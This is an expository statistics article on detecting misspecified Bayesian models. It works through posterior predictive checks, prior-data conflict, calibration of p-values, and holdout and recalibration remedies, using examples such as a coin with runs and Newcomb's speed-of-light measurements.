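# Detecting misspecification in Bayesian models with posterior predictive checks and prior-data conflict tests

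## What is a misspecified Bayesian model?

Bayesian inference is a way of learning from data in which probabilities express how plausible different explanations are, and in which Bayes' rule revises those probabilities as observations come in. It needs two ingredients. The likelihood, p(y | θ), gives the probability of data y for each value of an unknown quantity θ, the parameter. The prior, p(θ), spreads probability over the values of θ before anyone has looked at the data. Together they make up the model, and Bayes' rule turns them into the posterior, the distribution of θ given the data:

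p(θ | y) = p(θ) p(y | θ) / p(y)

The likelihood defines a family of distributions for the data, one for each value of θ. The model is correctly specified if one of them matches the process that produced the data, and misspecified if none does. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) uses this definition, which hardly any model in practical use satisfies. The posterior of a misspecified model is still a valid probability distribution, so computing it does not reveal the misspecification. Gelman, Meng and Stern therefore wanted every Bayesian analysis to include at least a check of whether the data rule the model out, because an analysis that assumes an implausible model can be badly misleading.

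### A coin that comes up in runs

Suppose a machine tosses a coin so that each toss has a 90% chance of showing the same face as the previous one. Heads and tails are equally common in the long run, but they come in runs that average ten tosses. An analyst unaware of this uses the textbook model, which assumes that tosses are independent, that each has the same unknown probability θ of heads, and that every θ between 0 and 1 is equally plausible beforehand.

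Before the first toss, this model implies a distribution of data called the prior predictive distribution, which is the likelihood averaged over the prior. Here it makes every number of heads from 0 to 20 in twenty tosses equally likely. The machine then produces ten tails followed by ten heads. The posterior for θ centres on 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.10. Averaging the likelihood over this posterior gives the posterior predictive distribution, which is the distribution of new data under the fitted model. Ten heads is now the most likely count in twenty new tosses.

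Under independence, any sequence of ten heads and ten tails has likelihood θ¹⁰(1 − θ)¹⁰, so a well-mixed sequence leads to the same posterior as a block of ten heads and a block of ten tails. The posterior depends only on the count, so it doesn't reflect the evidence against the model, all of which is in the order of the tosses.

More tosses do not help. The standard deviation of the posterior shrinks roughly as 0.5/√n, to 0.05 after a hundred tosses and 0.005 after ten thousand, so the analyst becomes more certain than the data justify. Because the tosses come in runs, the share of heads varies about three times as much from one long experiment to the next as it would with independent tosses, and the analyst's 95% interval contains the true long-run share in only about half of such experiments. Jewson reviews the general result that under misspecification the width of the posterior no longer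 matches the real sampling variation of the estimate.

### What the posterior narrows to

The posterior still narrows to something definite. Call the true distribution of the data q. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from q to an allowed distribution is the average, over data drawn from q, of

log( q(y) / p(y | θ) )

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how much worse an allowed distribution predicts the data than the true distribution would, in units of log probability. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. Under fairly general conditions, the posterior concentrates on the allowed distribution with the smallest divergence. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) traces this result to work by Berk in 1966, and *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006)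 extends it to models with infinitely many parameters. The conditions matter, since Ramamoorthi and colleagues give examples in which the posterior fails to settle on the closest distribution even though the prior puts weight on every Kullback-Leibler neighbourhood of it.

Most of these theorems assume independent data, but the coin's tosses are dependent. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, proved a version for data with complicated dependence, using the long-run divergence per observation. For the coin, this divergence is smallest at θ = 0.5, where it is still about 0.53 bits per toss because no value of θ produces runs. It is slightly larger at θ = 0.6, so the posterior density there shrinks relative to the density at 0.5 by about 2% per toss in the long run.

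Whether the closest model is close enough depends on what the analyst wants to know. Shalizi considers a binary process in which blocks of ones always have even length, and models it with chains in which the next symbol depends on a finite stretch of the past. No such chain is exactly right, but long enough chains approximate the process as closely as desired. The coin is a worse case. The analyst will get the long-run share of heads right, apart from the overconfidence, but will put the chance that ten more heads follow a head at about one in a thousand, when it is 35%. Gelman and Shalizi (2011), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, note that in general the damage to the quantities of scientific interest can range from none to profound.

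The divergence also penalises without limit any distribution that gives almost no probability to something that happens, so a few outlying observations can pull the "closest" distribution away from the bulk of the data, as Jewson notes.

### Four faults

In the coin example, the likelihood is at fault because it doesn't account for runs. At least three other things can go wrong in a Bayesian analysis, and they call for different remedies.

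A model can also be misspecified because its prior is badly placed. The teaching text *Posterior predictive checking* gives an example in which students are asked whether they treat the word "data" as singular. The prior puts 98% of its probability on the share who do being between 76% and 82%. In a sample of 35 students, 21 do, which is 60%. The posterior mean barely moves, from 0.791 to 0.786, and under the fitted model only about 1% of new samples would have 21 or fewer. The likelihood may be correct, but the prior has as much weight as about 1,090 earlier answers. Ten thousand new answers at the same 60% rate would lower the posterior mean to about 0.62. More data gradually reduce the influence of a bad prior, but they don't correct a wrong likelihood like the one in the coin example. They also can't correct a prior that gives the true value zero probability.

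Sources of evidence can also conflict. Suppose two laboratories each toss what they believe is the same coin 1,000 times, and one counts 700 heads and the other 300. A model with a single θ for both laboratories pools the data into 1,000 heads out of 2,000 tosses. Its posterior is centered at 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.011, although neither laboratory's data support that value. This is another case of a wrong likelihood, because the model falsely assumes that both sets of tosses share one θ. It has a separate name because each part of the model may fit its own data very well, and the misfit appears only when the parts are combined.

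The last fault, an error in computing the posterior, lies outside the model. For most models the posterior has no closed form, so software approximates it, often by long random simulation. Cook, Gelman and Rubin observed that analysts often write such software from scratch and rarely test it as thoroughly as public packages, which also contain errors. An inaccurate computation can make a good model look bad or hide the faults of a bad one.

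In practice, these faults can occur together. *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (Pierre, Régaldo-Saint Blancard and colleagues, 2025) describes a cosmological analysis that trained neural networks on simulated galaxy catalogues to compute posteriors. Networks that had done equally well in training gave markedly different posteriors for the same real observation. The simulator was the likely cause of what looked like a computational fault. The real data seemed to lie outside the range of its simulations, so the networks were extrapolating.

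### Why comparing models does not expose a wrong set

Assigning prior probabilities to several models and updating them on the data cannot reveal that all the models are misspecified. Their posterior probabilities must add up to one, so each model's share depends on its prior probability and on how well it predicted the data compared with the others. If every model made the data a million times less probable than the true distribution did, the factor of a million would cancel. Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, says that the posterior likewise ranks the available parameter values from less bad to worse, without showing whether the least bad is any good.

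Bayesian comparison of misspecified models can strongly favour one model even when both are equally wrong. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) compares two models of a fair coin with independent tosses, one with a 40% chance of heads and the other with 60%. Because the models are equally wrong, their posterior probabilities should ideally be near one half. But each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% model by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5, so a surplus of twelve heads or tails gives one model a posterior probability above 99%, and the typical surplus in a thousand tosses is about 32. One of the models passes 99% in 73% of data sets of a thousand tosses, and in 99% of data sets of a million. When Yang and Zhu replaced the 40% model with a more accurate 42% model, the 60% model still got a posterior probability above 99% in about 15% of data sets of a thousand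 tosses. The method does favour the better model eventually, but it is overconfident over a wide range of smaller sample sizes.

Yang and Zhu suspect that this is a major reason why Bayesian reconstructions of evolutionary trees so often have probabilities near 100%, even where different methods of analysis give conflicting trees. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents similar cases in macroeconomics and neuroscience, in which one model receives nearly all the probability although the models differ little on other measures of fit.

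Adding the values between the candidates sometimes fixes this problem. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) considers a similar pair, with heads at 20% or 80%, and finds that the problem disappears once the model includes every value in between. It would not help with the coin with runs, because the analyst's model already includes every θ from 0 to 1. The analyst also can't just add a candidate called "none of the above". Gelman and Shalizi point out that Bayes' rule would need the probability of the data under that candidate, and that including it would generally change the posterior a great deal.

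The absolute probability of the data, p(y), which cancels in the comparison, is no help on its own either, because any particular data set of reasonable length is improbable. Under the analyst's model, the sequence of ten tails and then ten heads had a prior predictive probability of about one in 3.9 million, but so did every well-mixed sequence with ten heads.

These limits also apply to AI systems meant to report Bayesian probabilities, such as the proposed "Scientist AI", which would estimate how probable statements are instead of pursuing goals. Gelman and Shalizi describe a fictional "Bayesian agent", now often approximated in software, that has a fixed set of hypotheses and learns only by Bayes' rule. Its probabilities presuppose that one of these hypotheses is exactly true, which the person relying on it does not believe. If every hypothesis treats the coin-tossing machine's tosses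 as independent, then after a head the system will report a probability of about 50% for another head, however many tosses it has observed, when the correct probability is 90%. Comparing its reports with the overall frequency of heads would not reveal the error, because half of all tosses are heads, so someone has to check the runs of heads and tails.

### The vocabulary of a check

Statisticians would measure the runs with a discrepancy, a quantity computed from the data, and sometimes also from the parameters, that is large when the model fails in one particular way. For the coin, a natural choice is the number of tosses that repeat the previous result. In ten tails followed by ten heads, this number is 18 out of a possible 19.

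The posterior predictive p-value is the posterior probability that replicated data (new data of the same size from the fitted model) give a discrepancy at least as large as the observed one. *Posterior predictive checking* computes it for a version of the same example, a basketball player who misses ten free throws and then makes ten, and gets 0.0005. In real data the signal is usually weaker. In *Checking the assumption of independence in binomial trials using posterior predictive checking*, Nalborczyk recorded whether participants turned up for 90 appointments in a psychology study. The record switched between presence and absence 28 times, whereas the fitted independent model gave 42 switches on average, and the p-value was 0.007. He attributed the pattern to the time of day.

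The choice of discrepancy determines which problems a check can detect. Using the number of heads instead of the number of repeats gives a p-value of about 0.56 for the twenty tosses, which does not indicate a problem.

A p-value is calibrated if it is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 when the model is correct. An analyst who flags a model whenever a calibrated p-value falls below 0.05 will therefore flag a correct model 5% of the time, which is the false-alarm rate. Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019), in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, explain that a p-value of 0.4 is unremarkable under a uniform distribution but would be surprising if correct models nearly always gave values close to 0.5. Posterior predictive p-values are not calibrated in general. Li and Huggins (2022), in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*, note that these p-values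 tend to be far from both 0 and 1, and so fail to detect wrong models.

Power is the probability that a check raises an alarm when the model is wrong in a stated way, and it depends heavily on what that way is. In a simplified case, the analyst knows that heads and tails are equally common and doubts only that the tosses are independent. Suppose the check raises an alarm when at least 14 of the 19 adjacent pairs match. If the tosses are independent, this happens 3.2% of the time, which is the false-alarm rate. The power is 99% against the machine above, which repeats itself nine times in ten, but only 16% against a machine that repeats itself six times in ten. Lowering the threshold to 13 pairs raises the 16% to 31%, but it also raises the false-alarm rate to 8.4%.

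## How does a posterior predictive check work?

Whether 18 repeats in twenty tosses is a lot depends on how many repeats the model would usually produce, so a check needs a reference distribution for its discrepancy. The statistician George Box proposed one in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980). He factored the joint probability of data and parameters as

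p(y, θ) = p(y) p(θ | y)

and gave the two factors different jobs. The posterior, p(θ | y), is for estimating the parameters. The prior predictive distribution, p(y), is for criticising the model.

### Box's prior predictive check

Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, spell out the procedure. It starts with an overall check, which is the probability that a data set Y drawn from the model would be no more probable than the observed data set y:

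Pr{ p(Y) ≤ p(y) }

A posterior predictive check ranks the observed data among all the data sets the model allows, so it doesn't matter that each data set is improbable on its own.

The overall check is crude, though, and gives misleading results for the coin. Each count of heads has a probability of 1/21, which the model divides equally among the sequences with that count. More sequences have ten heads than any other count, so each of these sequences is less probable than any sequence with a different count. The overall check therefore gives 1/21, or 0.048, both for ten tails followed by ten heads and for any well-mixed sequence with ten heads, which nobody would find suspicious. Bailey and Box acknowledge that the prior predictive distribution is hard to interpret for data of this kind when the prior is vague.

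Bailey and Box expected more from checks aimed at particular faults. The analyst picks a function of the data, g(y), that is sensitive to the suspected fault, works out its distribution under p(y), and sees where the observed value falls. For measurements assumed to follow a normal distribution, Bailey and Box run these checks in a fixed order, starting with the standardised residuals, which are each measurement's distance from the sample mean in units of the sample standard deviation. The distribution of these residuals doesn't depend on the true mean or variance, so a strange pattern in them suggests a problem with the likelihood. Next they compare the sample variance with its prior estimate, and then the sample mean with the prior mean. They go on to the posterior only if nothing looks wrong.

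Bailey and Box try this on ten measurements from a textbook by DeGroot. The sample variance is 1.8 times the prior guess, and the sample mean of 4.20 is about one standard unit from the prior mean of 2, because the prior was loose. Neither is unusual. But DeGroot had printed only the mean and the variance, so they could not use the residuals to check whether the data were normally distributed.

### Replacing the prior with the posterior

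Box's check doesn't indicate a problem with the coin model when g(y) is the number of repeats, because 18 or more repeats have a probability of about 0.11 under the prior predictive distribution. The uniform prior includes coins that land on the same side nearly every time, and such coins give long runs even when the tosses are independent. The posterior predictive distribution gives these coins very little weight after ten heads in twenty tosses, while the prior predictive distribution keeps them at their prior weight. This is why the posterior predictive p-value for the same sequence was only 0.0005.

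Gelman, Meng and Stern (1996), in *Posterior Predictive Assessment of Model Fitness via Realized Discrepancies*, trace the posterior version of the check to Guttman in 1967 and its formal Bayesian definition to Rubin in 1984. They explain that it differs from Box's version in how the experiment is repeated. In Box's version, each repetition uses a new parameter value drawn from the prior, whereas in the posterior version it uses the same value that produced the observed data. Because that value is unknown, the analyst draws a value from the posterior.

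The posterior version also works with priors that Box's version cannot use. Analysts often choose a flat prior over an unlimited range, which is not a proper probability distribution, so they cannot simulate data from it. The posterior is usually still proper. However, the posterior version is generally not calibrated, as Box's check is, because it uses the same data to fit the model and to test it.

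Gelman, Meng and Stern then added discrepancies that depend on the parameters as well as the data. They needed these for a problem in medical imaging. In positron emission tomography, a ring of detectors counts gamma rays, and a model reconstructs the image of the brain that produced them. One data set had 22,464 counts. The usual measure of misfit is the χ² discrepancy, the sum of the squared differences between each count and its expected value, each divided by the variance. For the best-fitting image it was about 30,000. Under a correct model it would almost never exceed 23,000, so something was clearly wrong.

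But if a better model had brought the discrepancy down to 22,000 or 20,000, it would have been hard to tell whether that model fit. Fitting an image uses up degrees of freedom, so the discrepancy should be well below 22,464 even for a correct model. It is hard to calculate how far below, because the image has more pixels than there are counts and pixel values can't be negative. Gelman recalls in *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks* (2014) that he got around this by averaging over the posterior. The analyst measures the misfit of both the real and simulated data at each plausible value of the parameters, and so doesn't need to know how many degrees of freedom the best fit used up.

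### The algorithm

The check needs a set of J draws from the posterior, θ₁ to θ_J, which the software has normally produced already in fitting the model. For each draw θ_j, the analyst does the following:

1. Simulate a replicated data set, y_rep,j, from the likelihood p(y | θ_j), of the same size as the real one.
2. Compute the discrepancy of the real data, D(y, θ_j), and of the replicated data, D(y_rep,j, θ_j), both at the same θ_j.
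3. Note whether the replicated discrepancy is at least as large as the real one.

The share of draws in which it is at least as large estimates the posterior predictive p-value:

p ≈ (1/J) × (number of j with D(y_rep,j, θ_j) ≥ D(y, θ_j))

If the discrepancy depends only on the data, as the number of repeats does, the analyst computes D(y) only once. The analyst can use the same replicated data sets for any number of discrepancies. Some discrepancies take more computation, such as the minimum χ² over all parameter values, which requires finding the best fit again for every replicated data set.

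The analyst also has to decide what stays fixed from one replication to the next, which usually includes the sample size. In a study of deaths among insured people, Gelman and colleagues kept the number of people at each age and the underlying death rates fixed within each replication, and let only the number of deaths vary.

### Newcomb's speed of light

In 1882 Simon Newcomb timed light over 7,442 metres. His 66 measurements, recorded as deviations from 24,800 nanoseconds, have become the standard example for these checks. Most lie between 16 and 40, but one is −2 and another is −44. In the model, they are independent draws from a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the prior is flat in μ and log σ. The sample mean is 26.2 and the sample standard deviation is 10.7. The posterior for μ is therefore centred on 26.2, with a standard deviation of about 1.3,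 and most of the posterior for σ lies within a few units of 10.7.

The smallest measurement, −44, is an obvious discrepancy, and the normal model doesn't allow for measurements like it. In replicated data sets the minimum is typically around 1, and the probability that it is −44 or lower is less than one in two million. If D in the formula above is the minimum, the p-value is very close to 1 instead of 0, because a replicated minimum is nearly always larger than −44. A p-value near 0 or 1 is a warning.

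The value of −2 is harder to detect. The two outliers more than double the estimate of σ, from about 5.1 to about 10.7, so more than a quarter of replicated data sets contain a value of −2 or lower. If the analyst had checked only −2, the model would have seemed fine.

The textbook of Gelman, Carlin, Stern and Rubin goes on to ask whether the rest of the data is lopsided. It uses

D(y, μ) = |y₍₆₁₎ − μ| − |y₍₆₎ − μ|

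where y₍₆₎ is the sixth smallest of the 66 measurements and y₍₆₁₎ the sixth largest. The discrepancy is positive if the upper one lies farther from μ than the lower one, and leaving out the five values at either end keeps the two outliers from entering it directly. In Newcomb's data these two measurements are 20 and 36.

Suppose one posterior draw has μ = 25 and σ = 11. The real data then have a discrepancy of 11 − 5 = 6. If the replicated data set has 11 as its sixth smallest value and 40 as its sixth largest, its discrepancy is 15 − 14 = 1. That is less than 6, so this draw does not count towards the p-value.

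Over all draws, the real discrepancy is 56 − 2μ, which averages 3.6 with a standard deviation of about 2.6. The replicated discrepancy averages 0 with a standard deviation of about 3.5, so it is the larger of the two in roughly one draw in five. Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk (2005), in *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values*, ran a million simulations and got a proportion of 0.208. The textbook has 0.26, from only 200 simulations, where the random error is about 0.03. It concludes that sampling variation easily explains any asymmetry. Even the average of 3.6 seems to come mostly from the outliers, which pull μ down. Measured from 27.75, the mean of the other 64 values, the discrepancy would be only 0.5.

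No discrepancy of this kind would have revealed the more serious problem with the measurements. On Newcomb's scale, the accepted speed of light corresponds to 33.0. The 95% posterior interval for μ runs from 23.6 to 28.9, or from 26.5 to 29.0 without the outliers, so it excludes the accepted value either way. Presumably something in the apparatus or the procedure shifted all the measurements. The check can't detect a constant shift, because the estimate of μ absorbs it and the replicated data then contain it too.

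### Choosing a discrepancy

If the analyst had chosen the sample mean as the discrepancy for Newcomb's data, the p-value would have been exactly 0.5. The posterior for μ centres on the observed mean, so replicated means fall above and below it equally often. The same holds for any other data under this model and prior. If −44 were replaced with −4,400, the posterior would move with the data and the p-value would stay at 0.5. The sample standard deviation also always gives exactly 0.5, because the model has a parameter for the spread as well. *Posterior and Prior Predictive Checks*, a chapter in the documentation for Stan, a popular program for Bayesian computation, gives means, standard deviations and quantiles as examples of what to compare. With this model, comparing means or standard deviations would not reveal any misfit.

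Hjort and colleagues worked out when a check on the mean has any force. They take n normal measurements with a known standard deviation σ, and a normal prior for the mean with standard deviation σ₀. The posterior mean is then a weighted average of the sample mean and the prior mean, and the sample mean gets the weight

ρ = nσ₀² / (nσ₀² + σ²)

The discrepancy is the distance between the sample mean and the true mean. With ten measurements, σ = 1 and a loose prior with σ₀ = 5, ρ is 0.996, and the p-value stays very close to one half for a wide range of sample means. With a tight prior, σ₀ = 0.1, ρ drops to 0.091. The posterior then hardly responds to the data, so the p-value is close to that of an ordinary significance test of whether the mean equals its prior value. This is why a check on a simple count worked in the example of the students and the word "data", where the prior far outweighed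 the sample.

So a discrepancy is more informative the less the fit can adjust to it. The standard deviation is useless for a normal model with a free σ, but it works well for a Poisson model of counts, where a single parameter sets both the mean and the variance. The lecture notes *Posterior Predictive Checks* add that the discrepancy should reflect what the analyst needs the model to get right. These two criteria can conflict, because often the analyst cares most about an average and the model has a parameter that matches it whatever the data are. It then makes sense to look for features that would make the average misleading, like the outliers in Newcomb's data.

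### Reading the graphs

Many analysts never compute a p-value. They often compare the data sets by eye, for example by drawing a smoothed density curve for the real data over the curves for many replicated data sets (Sennhenn-Reulen, 2025, *Prior-Posterior Derived-Predictive Consistency Checks for Post-Estimation Calculated Quantities of Interest (QOI-Check)*). The model fails to reproduce the data wherever the real curve leaves the band of replicated curves. With Newcomb's data, twenty replicated histograms are enough to show the misfit, because none of them has anything like the isolated bar at −44.

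Gelman and colleagues give an example in which a graph is more useful than a p-value. They fitted a model to deaths among insured people aged 35 to 64 that required the death rate to rise ever more steeply with age. The p-value for the χ² discrepancy was 6.3%, which suggests some misfit but doesn't show where. When they plotted the real data alongside nine replicated data sets, the real data stood out mostly at the highest ages. The recorded rate falls from about 19 deaths per thousand at age 61 to about 9 at age 63, while the model requires it to keep rising. An analyst who sees this drop knows which assumption to reconsider, or may suspect that people who keep their insurance into their sixties differ from those who don't.

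When the discrepancy depends on the parameters, its value for the real data varies across posterior draws, so it can't be marked as a single value on a histogram. Gelman and colleagues recommend a scatterplot with one point per posterior draw, with the discrepancy of the real data on the horizontal axis and that of the replicated data on the vertical axis. The p-value is the share of points above the diagonal. The plot also shows how far the points are from the diagonal, which matters because a p-value near zero can mean either a small misfit in a large data set or a severe misfit.

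An analyst who uses a graph still has to choose a discrepancy. Bailey and Box describe looking through residual plots as a search for any unusual feature, which the analyst can then summarise as a number and compare with its reference distribution. But someone who looks at enough features will find an odd one by chance. Even for a single feature chosen in advance, if the model is right and its parameters are known, the real data set will have a lower value than all of twenty replicated data sets about 5% of the time.

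### Two readings of the p-value

In his discussion with Greenland, Gelman takes the posterior predictive p-value literally, as a probability statement about replicated data. A value of 0.208 means that, given the model and Newcomb's data, there is a 21% chance that repeating the experiment would give at least as large a discrepancy. This reading is correct by definition and needs no assumption about how often the check would raise false alarms. Gelman, Meng and Stern chose "assessment" over "testing" for the same reason. They wanted to measure how the model and the data differ, not to test whether the model is true. But in *Gelman at the PSA* (2016), Gelman describes the same procedure as a Bayesian test, in which one assumes that the model is true and derives what a test statistic would look like in replicated data.

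Other statisticians want to use the p-value to decide whether to keep a model, which would require it to be calibrated. The check on Newcomb's mean gives a p-value of 0.5. This is accurate as a posterior probability, because a repetition is equally likely to have a higher or a lower mean, but it is useless for testing the model because every possible data set gives 0.5.

Gelman and colleagues discuss a case in which the classical test and the posterior predictive check lead to opposite conclusions. A linear model with 200 coefficients, fitted to 250 observations, has a minimum χ² of 80, where a correct model would have about 50. In the classical test, this excess of 30 is three standard deviations, and most analysts would reject the model. The posterior predictive check that measures χ² at each posterior draw has a much wider reference distribution, so the same excess is only one standard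 deviation, with a p-value of about 0.16. Gelman and colleagues defend the check on the grounds that the excess, though large relative to the 50 degrees of freedom left after the fit, is small relative to 250 observations and may do no harm to practical conclusions. This defence is reasonable if the analyst wants to know whether new data would look roughly like the old. It is less convincing if the analyst is interested in the coefficients themselves, because a small misfit in the predictions can accompany a serious error in some of them.

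The choice of reading hardly matters for Newcomb's smallest measurement, since a probability below one in two million counts against the normal model either way. It does matter for the asymmetry, which the textbook considers unremarkable at a probability of 0.208. Hjort and colleagues object that 0.208 could still be surprising on an uncalibrated scale.

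## Why do posterior predictive checks miss wrong models, and what repairs exist?

Whether a p-value of 0.208 is surprising for Newcomb's data depends on how often a correct model would give a value that low. A calibrated p-value would be that low 20.8% of the time. A posterior predictive p-value is usually that low less often, and sometimes almost never. The common explanation is that the data are used twice, to fit the model and to check it. Fitting pulls the model towards the data, so the replicated data resemble the real data more closely than new observations would.

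### What averaging over the posterior does

Suppose someone knew the true parameter θ. They could compute an ordinary p-value,

Q = Pr{ D(y_rep, θ) ≥ D(y, θ) | θ, y }

which is uniform for a correct model if the discrepancy is continuous. The analyst doesn't know θ and has to average Q over the posterior. The posterior predictive p-value is this average, P = E(Q | y), and averages vary less than the quantities that go into them.

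Meng made this precise in 1994. Rubin-Delanchy and Lawson (2018), in *Posterior predictive p-values and the convex order*, restate his result in terms of an ordering of random variables by how much they vary. X is less variable than Y in the convex order if

E h(X) ≤ E h(Y)

for every convex function h (one whose graph curves upwards, like the square) for which both expectations exist. Jensen's inequality says that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. So if U is uniform between 0 and 1,

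E h(P) = E h( E(Q | y) ) ≤ E h(Q) = E h(U)

and P is less variable than a uniform variable. Its mean is exactly 1/2, and its variance is at most the uniform variance of 1/12. All this assumes that the prior generated θ and the likelihood then generated the data, so it doesn't apply to improper priors.

For such a p-value, Meng proved only that Pr(P ≤ α) is at most 2α, so an analyst who flags every value of 0.05 or below might flag a correct model 10% of the time. Rubin-Delanchy and Lawson showed that this can happen by proving the converse of Meng's result, that every distribution less variable than the uniform one is the distribution of some posterior predictive p-value. For example, suppose Q can be calculated exactly from the data when it is above 0.1, but otherwise we can tell only that it is below 0.1. In the second case P is the average of the values from 0 to 0.1, which is 0.05, and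 this case comes up 10% of the time.

At the other extreme, P can cluster arbitrarily tightly around 1/2. A check is conservative if it raises fewer false alarms than its threshold suggests, and Rubin-Delanchy and Lawson found no general limit to how conservative these checks can be. Conservatism is the more familiar problem in practice.

### The normal mean, worked out

The problem can be severe in the normal model with a known standard deviation σ. Hjort and colleagues use the discrepancy D(y, θ) = n(ȳ − θ)²/σ², where ȳ is the mean of n measurements. The prior for θ is normal with mean θ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and ρ is again the weight of the sample mean in the posterior mean.

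Given θ, a replicated mean scatters around θ with standard deviation σ/√n, so D(y_rep, θ) is simply N², the square of a standard normal variable. The posterior for θ is normal with mean (1 − ρ)θ₀ + ρȳ and variance ρσ²/n. Subtracting θ from ȳ and rescaling gives

D(y, θ) = ( √ρ N₀ − (1 − ρ)z )², with z = √n(ȳ − θ₀)/σ

where N₀ is another standard normal variable, independent of N. The p-value is therefore

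p = Pr{ N² ≥ ( √ρ N₀ − (1 − ρ)z )² }

The observed mean enters this formula only through z, which is multiplied by 1 − ρ. With ten measurements, σ = 1, θ₀ = 0 and σ₀ = 5, that factor is 1/251. An observed mean of 10, which is two prior standard deviations from the prior mean, gives a p-value of 0.498. An observed mean of 50, ten prior standard deviations away, still gives 0.44. The observed mean would have to be about 219 for the p-value to fall to 0.05.

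More data make this worse. As n grows, ρ approaches 1 and the p-value approaches Pr(N² ≥ N₀²), which is 1/2 whatever the data are. Hjort and colleagues prove that, for a correct model, the p-value also approaches 1/2 in large samples with any smooth discrepancy that measures the standardised distance between θ and its maximum likelihood estimate (the value that makes the data most probable). Under the posterior, θ varies around the observed estimate in the same way as replicated estimates vary around θ under the likelihood, so each distance is equally likely to be the larger one.

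Hjort and colleagues also cite a case in which Bayarri and Berger got a p-value of 0.409 although the data conflicted seriously with the model. In the normal example above, an observed mean of about 63 would produce that p-value, even though it is more than twelve prior standard deviations from the prior mean.

This problem depends on the discrepancy, though. Moran and colleagues use a theorem by Robins, van der Vaart and Ventura on discrepancies that are approximately normal in large samples. If such a discrepancy is perfectly correlated with the posterior mean of the parameters, the p-value tends to 1/2 whether or not the model is right. If the two are independent, the p-value is calibrated. The number of repeats in the coin example is close to independent. The expected share of repeats is θ² + (1 − θ)², which is smallest at θ = 0.5 and hardly changes nearby, so fitting θ does little to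 help the model match the runs. For a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, the expected share would change with θ and the check would be more conservative.

### Taking the discrepancy out of the fit

If the problem is that the discrepancy influences the posterior, one remedy is to remove that influence. Bayarri and Berger proposed this in 2000 as the partial posterior predictive p-value. For a discrepancy D(y) that depends only on the data, the analyst replaces the posterior with

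p_partial(θ) ∝ p(θ) p(y | θ) / p(D(y) | θ)

and then simulates replicated data as before. Dividing by the probability density of the discrepancy leaves only what the rest of the data say about θ. For the smallest of Newcomb's measurements, this amounts to fitting the model to the other 65, given that none of them lies below −44.

The p-value is calibrated in large samples. Moran and colleagues add that it can use the data more efficiently than methods that hold out whole observations, because it loses only the information in one summary.

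The denominator is hard to compute because most models have no formula for the distribution of D(y) given θ. The analyst has to derive or approximate it for every new discrepancy. Li and Huggins think the need for these model-specific derivations is why these p-values don't seem to have caught on. The method also has a limit that more computing can't remove. In the normal example, the sample mean contains all the information in the data about θ, so dividing it out leaves only the prior. The check then becomes Box's prior predictive check, which doesn't work with a flat prior.

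### Putting the p-value on a uniform scale

Hjort and colleagues instead keep the posterior predictive p-value and recalibrate it. The analyst simulates B data sets from the prior predictive distribution, computes the posterior predictive p-value of each one as if it were the real data, and finds the share of these values that are no larger than the observed one:

p_cal = Pr{ p(Y) ≤ p(y) }, with Y drawn from the prior predictive distribution

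If the prior and the likelihood are both right, p_cal is uniform by construction, as long as p(Y) has a continuous distribution. For the normal mean, p_cal is the probability that the square of a standard normal variable exceeds z²/(1 + nσ₀²/σ²). Recalibration lowers the p-value from 0.498 to 0.046 for the observed mean of 10, and from 0.44 to less than 10⁻²² for the observed mean of 50. So 0.44 was extremely surprising, but we can see this only by comparing it with other simulated values.

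Recalibration requires a double simulation. If each of B p-values takes A replicated data sets, the procedure takes A × B of them, and usually B extra posterior fits. With a thousand of each, that is a million replicated data sets and a thousand fits. The analyst also needs a proper prior and has to take it seriously. If σ₀ were 50 instead of 5, the posterior would hardly change, but the recalibrated p-value for an observed mean of 10 would rise from 0.046 to 0.84. Hjort and colleagues consider this sensitivity appropriate because they want to assess the prior and the likelihood together, but it is awkward for analysts who chose a wide prior only for convenience.

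Moran and colleagues raise the more basic objection that rescaling a p-value cannot add information to it. They fit a normal model with known variance to data from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean, and use the sample mean as the discrepancy. With a loose prior or a lot of data, the p-value is close to 0.5 whether the data are normal or Cauchy. After recalibration it is uniform in both cases, so the check still doesn't detect that the model is wrong.

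This derivation takes ρ to 1, where the p-values differ from 0.5 only by simulation error and recalibration only ranks those errors. For smaller ρ, as in the example with a mean of 10, an accurate calculation detects a sample mean far from its prior value. But it could not distinguish Cauchy data from normal data with the same sample mean, so the objection holds when the likelihood has the wrong shape.

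### Holding data back

The most direct way to avoid using data twice is to split them. In the holdout predictive check of Moran and colleagues, the analyst fits the posterior to one part, y_obs, simulates replicated data from it, and compares their discrepancy with that of the other part, y_new:

p = Pr{ D(y_rep, θ) ≥ D(y_new, θ) | y_obs, y_new }

Li and Huggins developed the same method independently and call it the single split predictive check. Both papers prove that the p-value is calibrated in large samples if the discrepancy is approximately normal.

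Splitting the data lets the check detect that the normal model is wrong for Cauchy data. With n observations in each part and a loose prior, the fitted model implies that the two sample means will differ by about σ√(2/n). But the average of n Cauchy observations is as variable as a single one, so the real difference doesn't shrink as n grows. With σ = 1 and 100 observations in each part, a two-sided check at the 5% level rejects the normal model about 91% of the time, and with 1,000 in each part about 97%. The ordinary check with the same discrepancy would almost never reject it.

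Moran and colleagues also compared the methods on a regression with 100 coefficients and only 50 observations, varying how loose the prior on the coefficients was. With a loose prior the model overfits, meaning it fits the noise in the data and predicts new data badly. The holdout check rejected these models. The ordinary p-value stayed near 0.5, and its recalibrated versions varied more but did not reject the models either. The likelihood was correct throughout, so the holdout check was detecting a bad prior.

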